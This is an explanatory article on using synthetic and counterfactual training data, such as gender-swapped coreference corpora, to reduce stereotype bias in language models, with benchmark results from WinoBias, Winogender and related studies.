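# Synthetic training data for reducing bias and steering behaviour in language models

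## Coreference, stereotypes and training data

Synthetic training data is text that people or computer programs produce to train a language model, which is a program that learns from text to predict words. Developers collect most training text from the web, books and other sources, and use it largely as they find it. Because a model's behaviour depends on the text it learns from, developers can change that behaviour by adding text of their own making. They often add text to supply more mathematics or code, but since 2018 they have also done so to remove a bias or encourage a way of behaving. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, and Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, independently developed much the same method. They copied a training corpus, swapped the male and female words in the copy, and trained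 their models on both versions. Developers have since trained models on generated conversations, to discourage chatbots from agreeing with whatever the user believes, and on generated articles about how AI systems behave.

### One pronoun, two occupations

Both groups started from coreference resolution, the task of deciding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In the sentence "The farmer thanked the nurse because she had stopped the bleeding," a reader links "she" to the nurse, because nurses stop bleeding and people thank those who have helped them. If the sentence ended with "because she could walk again", "she" would refer to the farmer. Replacing "she" with "he" changes neither answer, since a nurse or a farmer can be a man or a woman. A system that changes its answer when the pronoun's gender changes must therefore be wrong about one of the two versions.

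In the US labour statistics that Zhao and colleagues used, women made up 90% of nurses and 22% of farmers. A sentence is pro-stereotypical if its correct reading fits the usual gender of the occupation, as when "she" refers to the nurse, and anti-stereotypical if it doesn't, as when "he" refers to the nurse.

When a sentence leaves open whom a pronoun refers to, a system that guesses from these figures will be right more often than not. If nine nurses in ten are women, for example, "she" is some evidence for the nurse. But this doesn't justify relying on the figures when the rest of the sentence settles the reference, and people largely agree on when it does. A separate paper with the same main title, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* by Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), used sentences with one person identified by occupation and one other participant, such as a paramedic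 who performs CPR on a passenger. In one version the pronoun refers to the paramedic, who "knew it was too late", and in the other to the passenger, who was "already dead". Ten online workers judged each of 720 sentences. Their answers matched the intended one 94.9% of the time, and the majority was right on all but two sentences, both of which used "they".

Rudinger and colleagues tested three coreference systems of the time on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the pronoun was male or female. A system built on hand-written rules changed its answer in 68% of the pairs, a statistical system in 28% and a neural network in 13%. The rule-based system would link "his" or "their" to a surgeon but not "her". People make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon at the hospital says the boy is "my son". Many listeners don't realise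 that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

### How a model learns the stereotype

Statistical and neural systems learn from a corpus in which people have marked the right answers. The neural systems score each pair of expressions for how likely the two are to refer to the same person. Training repeatedly compares the result with the marked answer and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the error, or loss, a little smaller. The procedure does not distinguish clues that bear on the meaning from clues that merely tend to occur with the right answer. If "nurse" and "she" mostly refer to the same person in the training documents, a higher score for that pair lowers the loss, so the model learns to give it one.

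Lu and colleagues tracked gender bias during training. They took sentences that differed only in "he" or "she", measured the gap between the scores a model gave the two versions, and averaged the size of the gap over a list of occupations. The gap widened as the loss fell, both in a coreference system and in a small language model. They concluded that optimisation itself encourages bias, which is fair as long as one remembers that the correlation came from the corpus and that optimisation reinforces whatever regularities it finds there.

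The corpus also skews more male than the world does. Zhao and colleagues found that over 80% of the entities referred to by a gendered pronoun in OntoNotes, the standard English dataset for training coreference systems, are male. Rudinger and colleagues compared employment, text and system output for the word "manager". Women held 38.5% of US manager jobs, but only 5.18% of the mentions of "manager" in a large body of web news were female, and the three systems never resolved a female pronoun to a manager. Systems can amplify the skew in this way because they have to choose one answer, and a modest lean in their scores can produce the same choice every time.

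Simple counts do not always show the skew. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) describes "reporting bias", which means that how often writers mention something need not match how often it occurs. For example, "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because few writers state what readers will assume. A model that learns from wider contexts still associates nurses with women.

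Much larger models have narrowed the gap without closing it. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models on WinoBias, which Zhao's group built from sentences that mention two occupations. On the sentences whose grammar settles the answer, the largest Llama 3 model was right 99.0% of the time in pro-stereotypical cases and 97.0% in anti-stereotypical ones. Falcon 40B, with a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 90.1% and 74.9%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so they are old by the standards of 2026. Scores from newer models would also need careful interpretation, because the sentences have been public since 2018 and, as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) cautions, modern models may have seen them in training.

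### Precision, recall and F1

A coreference system can go wrong by linking words that do not belong together or by missing links that exist. Precision is the share of the system's proposed links that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct links that the system found. A timid system that links only the obvious cases has high precision and low recall, and a reckless one has the opposite. F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

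F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a text contains 16 true links and a system proposes 10, of which 8 are right. Precision is 8/10, or 0.8, and recall is 8/16, or 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.62. This is closer to the lower value than the plain average of 0.65, so even perfect precision cannot make up for very low recall. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. There are several sensible ways to count the agreement between two groupings of words, and coreference papers conventionally average F1 over three of them. The two neural systems that Lu and colleagues tested scored 67.2 and 69.1 on the standard benchmark before any attempt to reduce bias.

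An F1 score for a whole corpus is a poor measure of bias, because ordinary text usually contains other evidence about who a pronoun refers to. The difference between F1 on pro-stereotypical sentences and F1 on anti-stereotypical ones is a better measure.

### Word embeddings and projection debiasing

The neural coreference systems of 2018 learned from a marked corpus, but they also used word embeddings that had already been trained on much larger collections of plain text. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in a model, and it can be pictured as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. Words that occur in similar contexts have arrows that point in similar directions. The differences between arrows also carry meaning. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so simple arithmetic can complete the analogy.

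Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that the same arithmetic also produces analogies based on gender stereotypes, using a popular embedding trained on Google News. They also proposed a remedy, projection debiasing, which researchers used as the baseline when they first compared swapping gendered words with another method.

To find a gender direction, Bolukbasi's group took ten pairs such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, computed the difference between the vectors in each pair, and extracted the direction that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences. If *g* is this direction and *w* is a word's vector, both of length one, the product *w*·*g* measures how far the word leans to the female or the male side. The neutralising step subtracts this component, replacing *w* with *w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*, and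 rescales the result to length one. "Nurse" then has no component along *g*, while words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep theirs. An equalising step then adjusts pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" until they differ only along *g*, so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally far from both.

The method worked well by the researchers' own measure. They used the embedding to generate 150 analogies to she–he and asked ten people to judge each one. A majority of the judges saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the treatment and in 6% after it. The original embedding returned "nurse" as the female counterpart to "doctor", while the treated one returned "physician". Scores on standard tests of word meaning barely changed.

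A word's lean along one direction is only one sign of its gender bias. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most female-leaning and the 500 most male-leaning words and used an algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, against 99.9% for the original vectors. "Nurse" no longer lay closer to "she" than to "he", but it still lay close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens job applications could discriminate through such associations without using a pronoun.

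Projection also causes problems when the embedding is part of a larger model. Lu and colleagues applied it to a coreference system that keeps adjusting its embeddings during training. Projection before training cut the measured bias by only 15%, because the system relearned much of it from the corpus. Projection after training cut it by 69% but lowered F1 by about three points, because the rest of the network had adapted to the original embeddings. Projection after training also left a language model close to useless, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, from 83 to 1,128.

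Projection can also remove too much. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, tested embeddings on analogies that debiasing should preserve, such as boy–girl and nephew–niece. On a large newspaper corpus, the error rate was 9.3% for untreated embeddings and 27.1% for the best version of projection, while swapping words in the corpus reduced the error. They also preferred swapping because it requires fewer assumptions about how a model stores the bias. However, they found that plain swapping also leaves stereotyped words clustered together.

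### Pretraining, midtraining and fine-tuning

Modern language models are trained in several stages, and synthetic text can be used in any of them. Pretraining, the first stage, is by far the largest. The model learns to predict the next word, or in some designs a hidden word, in a huge and varied collection of text. The text itself supplies the right answers, so no one has to label them. A model gets most of its knowledge of language and the world from this stage, along with many of its associations between words.

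Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less data. Developers train the model on examples of one task, or of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good answers. Fine-tuning is part of posttraining, which also includes methods that reward a model for good responses.

Midtraining comes between pretraining and the final stage of training. The model still learns to predict text, but from selected documents, usually mixed with ordinary pretraining text. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe it as a stage that refines data quality and extends the length of text a model can handle. The term is recent, and *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024. It has no standard definition, but Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use a working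 definition of any intermediate phase that uses less data than pretraining and more than the final stage.

They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model, making code 20% of the mix from an early point onwards, and then fine-tuned it on Python. Its loss on unseen Python was 1.89, against 2.17 for a model without the extra code. Extra mathematics made no difference to the Python result. A large share of code worked if it was introduced early, but code introduced late had to be a smaller share. The models were small and the experiments were about programming, so it is unclear how far the pattern applies to bias or conduct.

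### Three kinds of synthetic data

Developers use synthetic texts to reduce bias and unwanted behaviour in language models. These texts differ in what a model can learn from them, and that difference matters more than whether they come from a person, a rule or another model.

Developers can add edited copies of training passages to teach a model that a feature should not affect its answer. For example, a corpus might contain 90 passages in which a nurse is "she" and 10 in which a nurse is "he". If the developer copies all 100, swaps the pronouns in the copies and keeps the labelled answers, the combined corpus has 100 passages of each kind. The pronoun's gender then no longer helps the model identify the nurse, and the developer does not have to specify which clue it should use instead. But the method changes only the words on the developer's list, and it assumes that the right answer stays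 the same after the swap. Lu and colleagues did not swap gendered words that referred to a named person, because doing so everywhere would make the text call Queen Elizabeth a king.

A written example pairs a situation with a response that the developer approves of, and the model learns to produce similar responses. For example, a user might say that he is a physicist and that the sun circles the earth, and the reply politely disagrees. Such examples suit fine-tuning, and they can cover behaviour that no exchange of words could express. However, the model may learn something narrower than the developer meant, such as disagreeing with self-described physicists. Detecting this requires a held-out test with content or a format that the training examples did not use.

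A generated document describes the world or the model itself. It might be a news story about an AI system that reports its own mistake to its operators, or an article on how a particular assistant treats its users. It contains no question or approved reply, and the model learns from it as from any other article, by predicting its words. Such documents therefore suit pretraining and midtraining, and *OctoThinker* lists large-scale synthetic data among the usual ingredients of midtraining. They shape behaviour less directly than any other kind of synthetic data. A model can learn to predict sentences about an honest assistant and still give dishonest answers, so a developer using these documents has to test the model's answers as well as whether it knows the description.

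## Swapping gender in a coreference corpus

In 2018 Zhao and colleagues tested whether editing a corpus can remove a gender stereotype. They wrote WinoBias, a set of test sentences that detects the stereotype, and retrained two coreference systems on OntoNotes together with a gender-swapped copy of it. The gap in performance between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences almost disappeared. It is less clear how much this proves, partly because the test and the edit to the corpus are so similar.

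### WinoBias and Winogender

WinoBias has 3,160 sentences, half for development and half for a final test. Each mentions two people by occupation and refers to one of them with a pronoun. The occupations come from a list of 40, and US labour statistics for 2017 determine which gender is treated as stereotypical for each. Women made up 2% of carpenters and 95% of secretaries. But editors (52% women) also count as stereotypically female and salespeople (48%) as stereotypically male, so a WinoBias score averages over strong stereotypes and some that hardly exist.

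The sentences follow two templates. In Type 1, working out who the pronoun refers to requires knowledge of the world. In "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with many pending cases", the reader has to know that people with too much work hire help. In Type 2, grammar is enough. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", the pronoun can't refer to the carpenter, because English would then require "himself". Each sentence appears with a male and a female pronoun, and every occupation is the right answer equally often.

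A system passes if it is as accurate on pro-stereotypical sentences as on anti-stereotypical ones, in both types. A system that chose between the occupations at random would pass, so one also has to look at the accuracy scores themselves.

The Winogender schemas, a set of 720 sentences by Rudinger and colleagues, serve much the same purpose as WinoBias. They cover 60 occupations, and each sentence names only one, whereas WinoBias sentences always name two. They vary more in structure than WinoBias sentences but do not separate grammar from world knowledge.

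Winogender also includes "they", which exposed a failure that WinoBias cannot detect. The neural system linked "he" to the occupation in 87% of the sentences and "she" in 80%, but "they" in only 36%, and it often linked "they" to neither person. Swapping "he" and "she" in a training corpus adds no examples of singular "they", so there is no reason to expect it to fix this failure.

Rudinger and colleagues also singled out the sentences in which relying on an occupation's usual gender gives the wrong answer. The neural system's accuracy with female pronouns was 36.7% on these sentences and 50.8% on the rest. The difference was much smaller with male pronouns, 46.7% against 49.2%.

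### How the swap works

OntoNotes mentions fewer women than men, and Zhao and colleagues found that male mentions are also more than twice as likely as female ones to contain a job title. The corpus therefore has few examples of women with stated jobs.

Changing "his" to "her" in "John went to his house" would put a male name next to a female pronoun. Zhao's group therefore first ran an automatic name finder over the corpus and replaced each name with a code that stayed the same throughout a document. The sentence became "E1 went to his house", and its swapped copy became "E1 went to her house".

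To build a list of gendered words and their counterparts, they then collected the distinct expressions in the OntoNotes development set and showed each one to five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The workers marked each expression as male, female or neither, and rewrote the gendered ones for the other gender. The researchers compared the wording before and after to derive rules such as "she" to "he", "Mr." to "Mrs." and "mother" to "father". Where the workers' replacements differed, the researchers used the most frequent one. Gendered words that do not occur in the development set have no rule, so they are left unchanged.

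"Her" corresponds to "him" in "the nurse called her" and to "his" in "her house", so always using the most frequent replacement would be wrong in one of these cases. The researchers used the word's part of speech to choose between "him" and "his".

Finally, Zhao and colleagues applied the rules to every matching word in OntoNotes and trained the systems on the anonymised original and its swapped copy together. The marked links between expressions carry over to the copy, so it needed no new annotation. The resulting corpus is available to download from their project page.

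### What closed the gap

The neural system also used GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings that carries stereotypes of its own. Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a version that had undergone projection debiasing, and retrained the system with different combinations of measures. These are the F1 scores on the development data, with each gap calculated as the pro-stereotypical score minus the anti-stereotypical one:

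| Measures | OntoNotes | Type 1 pro | Type 1 anti | Gap | Type 2 pro | Type 2 anti | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 88.7 | 75.2 | 13.5 |
| Codes for names | 66.4 | 73.5 | 51.2 | 22.3 | 86.3 | 70.3 | 16.0 |
| Codes, debiased embeddings | 66.5 | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 | 81.4 | 82.3 | −0.9 |
| Codes, swapping | 66.2 | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 | 86.5 | 83.7 | 2.8 |
| All of these | 66.3 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 | 81.3 | 83.4 | −2.1 |

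With all the measures in place, the Type 1 gap shrank from 26.6 points to 1.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The anti-stereotypical score rose by 13.4 points, but the pro-stereotypical score fell by 12.1, so only about half of the reduction came from better answers and the average hardly changed. The original system had presumably got some pro-stereotypical sentences right because of the pronoun's gender. The new training removed that cue without teaching the system more about the situations that determine whom the pronoun refers to.

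On the final test set, the Type 1 average was 61.3 both before and after. The Type 2 average fell by almost five points, although those sentences can be resolved by grammar alone. The pro-stereotypical Type 2 score fell from 88.6 to 78.4, while the anti-stereotypical score rose only from 77.3 to 78.0, so the gap closed almost entirely because the model did worse on pro-stereotypical sentences. Zhao and colleagues report no significant effect on overall WinoBias performance. The development scores support this, but the fall in the Type 2 test average is hard to reconcile with it.

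Replacing names with codes also cut the Type 1 gap by about four points, but it slightly widened the Type 2 gap. It accounts for nearly all of the drop in performance on ordinary text, since OntoNotes F1 fell by 1.3 points when names were replaced and by only another 0.1 when the other measures were added. With the names replaced, swapping reduced the Type 1 gap to 5.9 points, and debiased embeddings without swapping reduced it to 7.9. Their effects evidently overlap, because swapping removes only another 6.8 points if the embeddings are already debiased. Zhao's group did not report a run that used swapping without the codes.

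They also retrained the statistical system, which learns how much weight to give to features its designers chose and uses an outside list of how often nouns occur as male or female. With names already replaced, balancing the counts in that list cut the system's Type 1 gap from 9.1 points to 0.2, whereas swapping gender in the corpus cut it only to 7.7. Editing a corpus changes what a system learns from that corpus, and this system seems to have got most of its stereotypes from outside it.

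### Does a pass mean that the bias is gone?

Zhao and colleagues write that their approach "completely eliminates bias when evaluating on WinoBias". The claim is limited to that test, and they warn in a footnote that a system may be biased even if the test does not show it. Rudinger and colleagues give the same warning about Winogender.

Particular caution is needed here because WinoBias tests almost exactly what the swap is designed to change. The swap aims to give every occupation in the corpus as many male pronouns as female ones, and WinoBias measures how far a system favours one or the other for an occupation. Winogender would have been a somewhat more independent check, but Zhao's group left a comparison on both datasets to future work.

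Zhao and colleagues checked whether the bias mattered in ordinary text by swapping the gendered words in the anonymised OntoNotes development set and comparing the systems' scores on the two versions. The neural system's F1 fell from 66.4 to 65.9 and the statistical system's from 61.3 to 60.3. By this measure there was little bias to remove, and mistakes in the swapping may explain some of the small loss. The researchers conclude that systems often don't use a pronoun's gender when they have enough other evidence.

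This does not make the bias harmless, since most pronouns in OntoNotes presumably have nothing to do with anyone's occupation. The results on WinoBias and OntoNotes are compatible if the stereotype mainly affects the model's answers in hard cases.

### The same swap with ELMo

Newer coreference systems soon added ELMo, which gives a word a different vector in each sentence instead of a fixed one. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined whether ELMo introduced bias of its own and whether swapping would still work. In ELMo's training corpus, male pronouns outnumber female ones by 5.3 million to 1.6 million. Even alongside stereotypically female occupations, male pronouns are more than twice as common. The researchers trained a classifier to infer a person's gender from ELMo's vector for the occupation word alone, and it was right for 95.1%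 of the men and 80.6% of the women.

The system with ELMo scored 72.7 on OntoNotes, five points more than the 2018 system. On Type 1 sentences, it scored 79.1 on the pro-stereotypical set, up from 76.0, but its score on the anti-stereotypical set, where sentences contradict a stereotype, was 49.5, almost the same as the earlier 49.4. The gap between the two sets therefore grew from 26.6 to 29.6 points.

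Retraining on the swapped corpus, again with debiased fixed embeddings, reduced the gap to 1.0 even though ELMo was unchanged. As before, the pro-stereotypical score fell sharply, to 65.9. OntoNotes F1 dropped to 71.0.

The researchers also tried a method that needs no retraining. They ran ELMo on each test sentence and on its gender-swapped copy, and gave the coreference system the average of the two sets of vectors. This nearly closed the gap on Type 2 but left a gap of more than 11 points on Type 1. They conclude that averaging helps only when a sentence contains other strong evidence.

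### Stereotypes without gendered words

A stereotype can also affect how a system interprets a sentence with no gendered words. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) uses sentences such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", where "they" refers to the nurse. Swapping the two occupations makes "they" refer to the doctor. People associate nursing with women, and writers remark on women's looks more often than men's, so a system may more readily link "beautiful" to the nurse. All the adjectives are stereotypically female; half are favourable and half are unfavourable, such as "hysterical". The stereotype matches the correct answer in 4,096 sentences and conflicts with it in another 4,096.

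Dawkins trained a system with ELMo on OntoNotes and found a gap of 29.0 points on WinoBias and 17.4 on the new test, SoWinoBias. Swapping alone reduced these to 8.0 and 6.4. Projection debiasing alone did about as well on WinoBias, with a gap of 7.4, but left a gap of 14.3 on SoWinoBias. Combining the two, essentially the 2018 recipe, reduced the WinoBias gap to 2.1 but raised the SoWinoBias gap to 27.0. A developer who looked only at WinoBias would therefore have chosen the system with the largest gap on SoWinoBias.

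The combined treatment raised the system's accuracy on SoWinoBias from 46.8% to 50.1% on anti-stereotypical sentences and from 64.2% to 77.1% on pro-stereotypical ones, so the gap between them widened. Swapping worked best on that test with GN-GloVe, embeddings that confine gender to one component so that a developer can drop it, and the gap was then only 2.4 points. On WinoBias, however, the same system overcorrected and did seven points better on anti-stereotypical sentences than on pro-stereotypical ones.

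These sentences are artificial and nearly identical in structure, and "they" could refer to both people. Dawkins reports one score per configuration, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. But the results suggest that swapping changes some associations that projection does not, and that adding a second remedy can make things worse.

### Large language models on WinoBias

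Researchers now test general language models by turning WinoBias sentences into questions. AI Snake Oil's *Quantifying ChatGPT’s gender bias* (2023) reported that GPT-4 answered 26% of the anti-stereotypical Type 1 questions wrongly, compared with 8% of the pro-stereotypical ones. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 34% and 12%. The prompts required one-word answers, which may have exaggerated the bias, but both models had probably seen the dataset during training, which should have made the questions easier. For that reason, Kotek, Dockum and Sun wrote new sentences for *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) and found bias in the four models they tested.

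Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, give more recent figures for five models with public weights. They tested each model on correct English and on copies with mistakes typical of people learning the language. In real learners' texts, mistakes affect some 10–20% of the words. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Pro, no errors | Anti, no errors | Pro, 20% errors | Anti, 20% errors |
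|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 59.8 | 85.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.7 | 70.7 | 87.8 | 64.7 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 94.7 | 78.7 | 91.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 95.3 | 83.9 | 92.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96.7 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 83.3 |

On correct English, the gap ranges from 29.2 points for the Llama model to 6.7 for the largest Qwen model, and among the three Qwen models it shrinks with size. Mistakes in the text lower every score, but lower the anti-stereotypical ones more. In the sentence about the carpenter who helped "him", the Mistral model correctly chose the housekeeper ten times out of ten. After the researchers garbled the sentence, it chose the carpenter eight times, and in one answer explained that "housekeeper" typically refers to a woman. With "her" and the same mistakes, it still chose correctly every time. As with OntoNotes in 2018, the stereotype seems to matter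 most when better evidence is hard to use.

This suggested a remedy that swaps no gendered words. Marcuzzi and colleagues took a set of similar reasoning puzzles, removed every item with a gendered word or a WinoBias occupation, and inserted learners' mistakes into the rest. They fine-tuned one copy of the Llama model on these puzzles and another on the clean versions. As the number of mistakes in WinoBias sentences increased, the gap grew less in the copy trained on the faulty puzzles. They tried this on only one model, but the result shows that synthetic data can reduce reliance on a stereotype by making the proper evidence easier to use.

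For budget reasons, Marcuzzi's group tested no closed models and none above 32 billion parameters, so their results are little evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, but on a different task. They showed ten models short phrases in a child's style, such as one about a favourite doll, and asked for a possible writer's name, age and gender. A score of 0 means the answers always followed the stereotype, and a score of 1 means they always went against it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.098 on feminine phrases and 0.093 on masculine ones, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.115 and 0.120. None of the ten models reached 0.4 on either kind of phrase.

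The phrase leaves the writer's gender open, and a child who writes about a doll is probably more likely to be a girl, so these answers are not mistakes in the way that a wrong answer on WinoBias is. The test shows that the models make this association, but not that they would follow it when the evidence in a sentence contradicts it.

Small differences between models should also be interpreted cautiously, because the wording of a prompt affects the result. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), models filled in a missing pronoun in sentences adapted from Winogender. A preceding sentence with a gendered pronoun shifted the choice in all the models tested. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that adding an explicit instruction to the prompt changed between 9% and 32% of the Winogender decisions made by reward models, which score other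 models' answers during training.

### Associations in models that pass explicit tests

AI Snake Oil suggested that fine-tuning corrects a chatbot's explicit statements but leaves the correlations it learned earlier. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar split. GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on three standard tests. For instance, when a question about two social groups lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 answered that there wasn't enough information in 98% of cases.

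They then adapted a method from psychology, the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, and told it to write one of the names next to each word. If half the words concern weddings and half concern offices, the score is

bias = (wedding words given to Julia / all words given to Julia) + (office words given to Ben / all words given to Ben) − 1

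If Julia gets five wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets the reverse, the bias is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. It would be 1 if the words were completely separated and 0 if they were evenly divided. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, the researchers found stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they examined about race, gender, religion and health.

The associations also showed up in decisions. When asked to assign the two to lead workshops on weddings and management, GPT-4 tended to give management to Ben, although it rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people. For each one-point increase in the association score, the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group were about 2.7 times as high. The bias was weaker when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. It then favoured female students studying science 91% of the time and studying the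 humanities 100% of the time.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their decision task closely mirrors the word test, which makes the connection between the two less surprising. They also do not regard a score of zero as the goal, because a model without these associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype. For that reason, the word test is more useful as a warning than as a target for training.

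Later work suggests that the split persists in newer models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering reduces implicit bias, but only in some models. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) covers seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and reports that they often refuse tasks that ask for a stereotype openly but rarely refuse tasks that ask for one indirectly. Most of the models answered one set of prompts, and their answers reproduced the stereotype almost every time.

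## Counterfactual data augmentation as a general method

Zhao and colleagues built their swap for a single task, but Lu and colleagues described much the same procedure as a method for any task and any feature of a text, and named it counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). They also tried it on a language model. Cheng, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2021) later repeated their definition almost unchanged in *Causal Learning for Socially Responsible AI*. CDA assumes that the swap leaves the correct answer unchanged, which is a safer assumption for coreference than for language modelling.

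### Score bias

An intervention is a rule that changes one feature of a text, such as gender, and leaves the rest alone. The original text and the changed copy form a matched pair. Lu's group called their simplest intervention naive. It replaces every gendered word on a list with its counterpart, so "The doctor ran because he is late" becomes "The doctor ran because she is late". If a model scores the two sentences differently, the pronoun must be the cause, because nothing else has changed.

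For coreference, the score is the one that the system gives to the link between the occupation and the pronoun. For the language model, the researchers supplied the words "He is a" and took the logarithm of the probability it gave to "doctor" as the next word. If *s* is the score and *D* is a set of matched pairs (*a*, *b*), with the male version first, the score bias is

*B*(*D*) = mean of *s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*) over all pairs in *D*

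A positive value means the model favours the male version. To cover a list of occupations, Lu's group computed *B* for each one and averaged the absolute values, so that a lean towards "he" for doctors would not cancel a lean towards "she" for nurses.

In their example, "doctor" had a log-probability of −9.72 after "he" and −9.77 after "she", a difference of 0.05. "Nurse" had −8.99 and −8.97, a difference of −0.02. The logarithms are natural, so "doctor" was about 5% more likely after "he", and "nurse" about 2% more likely after "she". The mean absolute bias for these two occupations is (0.05 + 0.02)/2, or 0.035, whereas the signed mean would be 0.015.

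The full test put more than 60 occupations into 20 short templates for coreference and four for language modelling. One coreference template was "The [occupation] ate because he was hungry". In the language-modelling templates, the pronoun comes before the occupation, so the occupation's probability is conditional on the pronoun. A model therefore does not count as biased merely because its corpus contains more men than women.

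Unlike WinoBias sentences, the coreference templates mention only one person, so a system has little opportunity to link the pronoun to someone else. Score bias can therefore detect a preference too weak to change any answer, and a large reduction in score bias need not mean fewer mistakes.

### Balancing the corpus

Suppose that a dataset *D* consists of inputs *x* with right answers *y*, and that *c* is an intervention. The augmented dataset is

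*D* ∪ {(*c*(*x*), *y*)}

It contains every original example and an altered copy of each, and the copy keeps the original's answer.

In an invented corpus, 1,000 sentences begin with "he", 80 of them about doctors, and 400 begin with "she", 20 of them about doctors. A model that learned these frequencies would give "doctor" a probability of 8% after "he" and 5% after "she", a score bias of about 0.47. Adding a gender-swapped copy of each sentence gives each pronoun 1,400 sentences, 100 of them about doctors. A model that learned the new frequencies would give "doctor" a probability of 100/1,400, or about 7%, after either pronoun, and the score bias would be zero.

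A model trained on a balanced corpus can still use gender, even though doing so no longer helps it predict. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tried a more direct method on classifiers that flag toxic comments. They added a penalty to the training loss in proportion to the difference between the model's scores for a comment and for its altered copy. A multiplier sets the penalty's weight relative to ordinary errors. They also tried CDA and a method that replaces all words for social groups with one placeholder. In their abstract, they credit the penalty and the placeholder, but not CDA, with solving the problem.

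CDA, as defined, can be applied to attributes other than gender. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applies the idea to reward models, which learn from pairs of chatbot answers in which people preferred one to the other. It reports that features such as jargon tend to accompany the preferred answers, so the models learn to favour these features for their own sake. The remedy is to rewrite the rejected answer with more jargon and keep it labelled as rejected. Fine-tuning on such pairs brought the models closer to human preferences for all five features in the study, with the largest corrections for jargon and vagueness. Because the jargon is always added to the rejected answer, these pairs do more than balance the data, and a model could learn from them to penalise jargon instead of just ceasing to favour it.

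### Results for coreference and language modelling

Lu's group tested two neural coreference systems and a small language model trained on Wikipedia text. The first coreference system keeps its word embeddings fixed, and the second adjusts them during training. The main experiments used the "grammatical intervention", which leaves gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person. The bias figures for coreference and language modelling are on different scales.

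| Model | Measures | F1 or perplexity | Occupation bias | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coreference system | None | F1 67.2 | 3.00 | |
| | CDA | F1 67.4 | 1.03 | −66% |
| | Projection | F1 67.1 | 2.03 | −32% |
| | CDA and projection | F1 67.1 | 0.51 | −83% |
| Second coreference system | None | F1 69.1 | 2.95 | |
| | CDA | F1 69.0 | 0.93 | −68% |
| | CDA, projection before training | F1 68.5 | 0.72 | −75% |
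| | CDA, projection after training | F1 66.1 | 2.03 | −31% |
| | CDA, projection before and after | F1 65.9 | 2.89 | −2% |
| Language model | None | Perplexity 83 | 0.054 | |
| | CDA, grammatical | Perplexity 84 | 0.029 | −46% |
| | CDA, naive | Perplexity 84 | 0.008 | −85% |
| | Projection after training | Perplexity 1,128 | 0.015 | −72% |

CDA alone removed about two thirds of the measured bias in both coreference systems, with almost no loss in F1. Adding projection to the first system brought the reduction to 83%.

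In the second system, the combination with projection both before and after training overcorrected and reversed the bias. The average absolute bias barely changed, from 2.95 to 2.89, but Lu's group also averaged the biases with their signs, and that average went from +2.74 to −2.89. The treated system's two averages are equal in size, which is possible only if no occupation still leaned towards "he".

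Lu's group called this overcorrection but did not explain it. Perhaps the rest of the network had learned to offset the gender component in the embeddings and kept doing so after projection removed that component.

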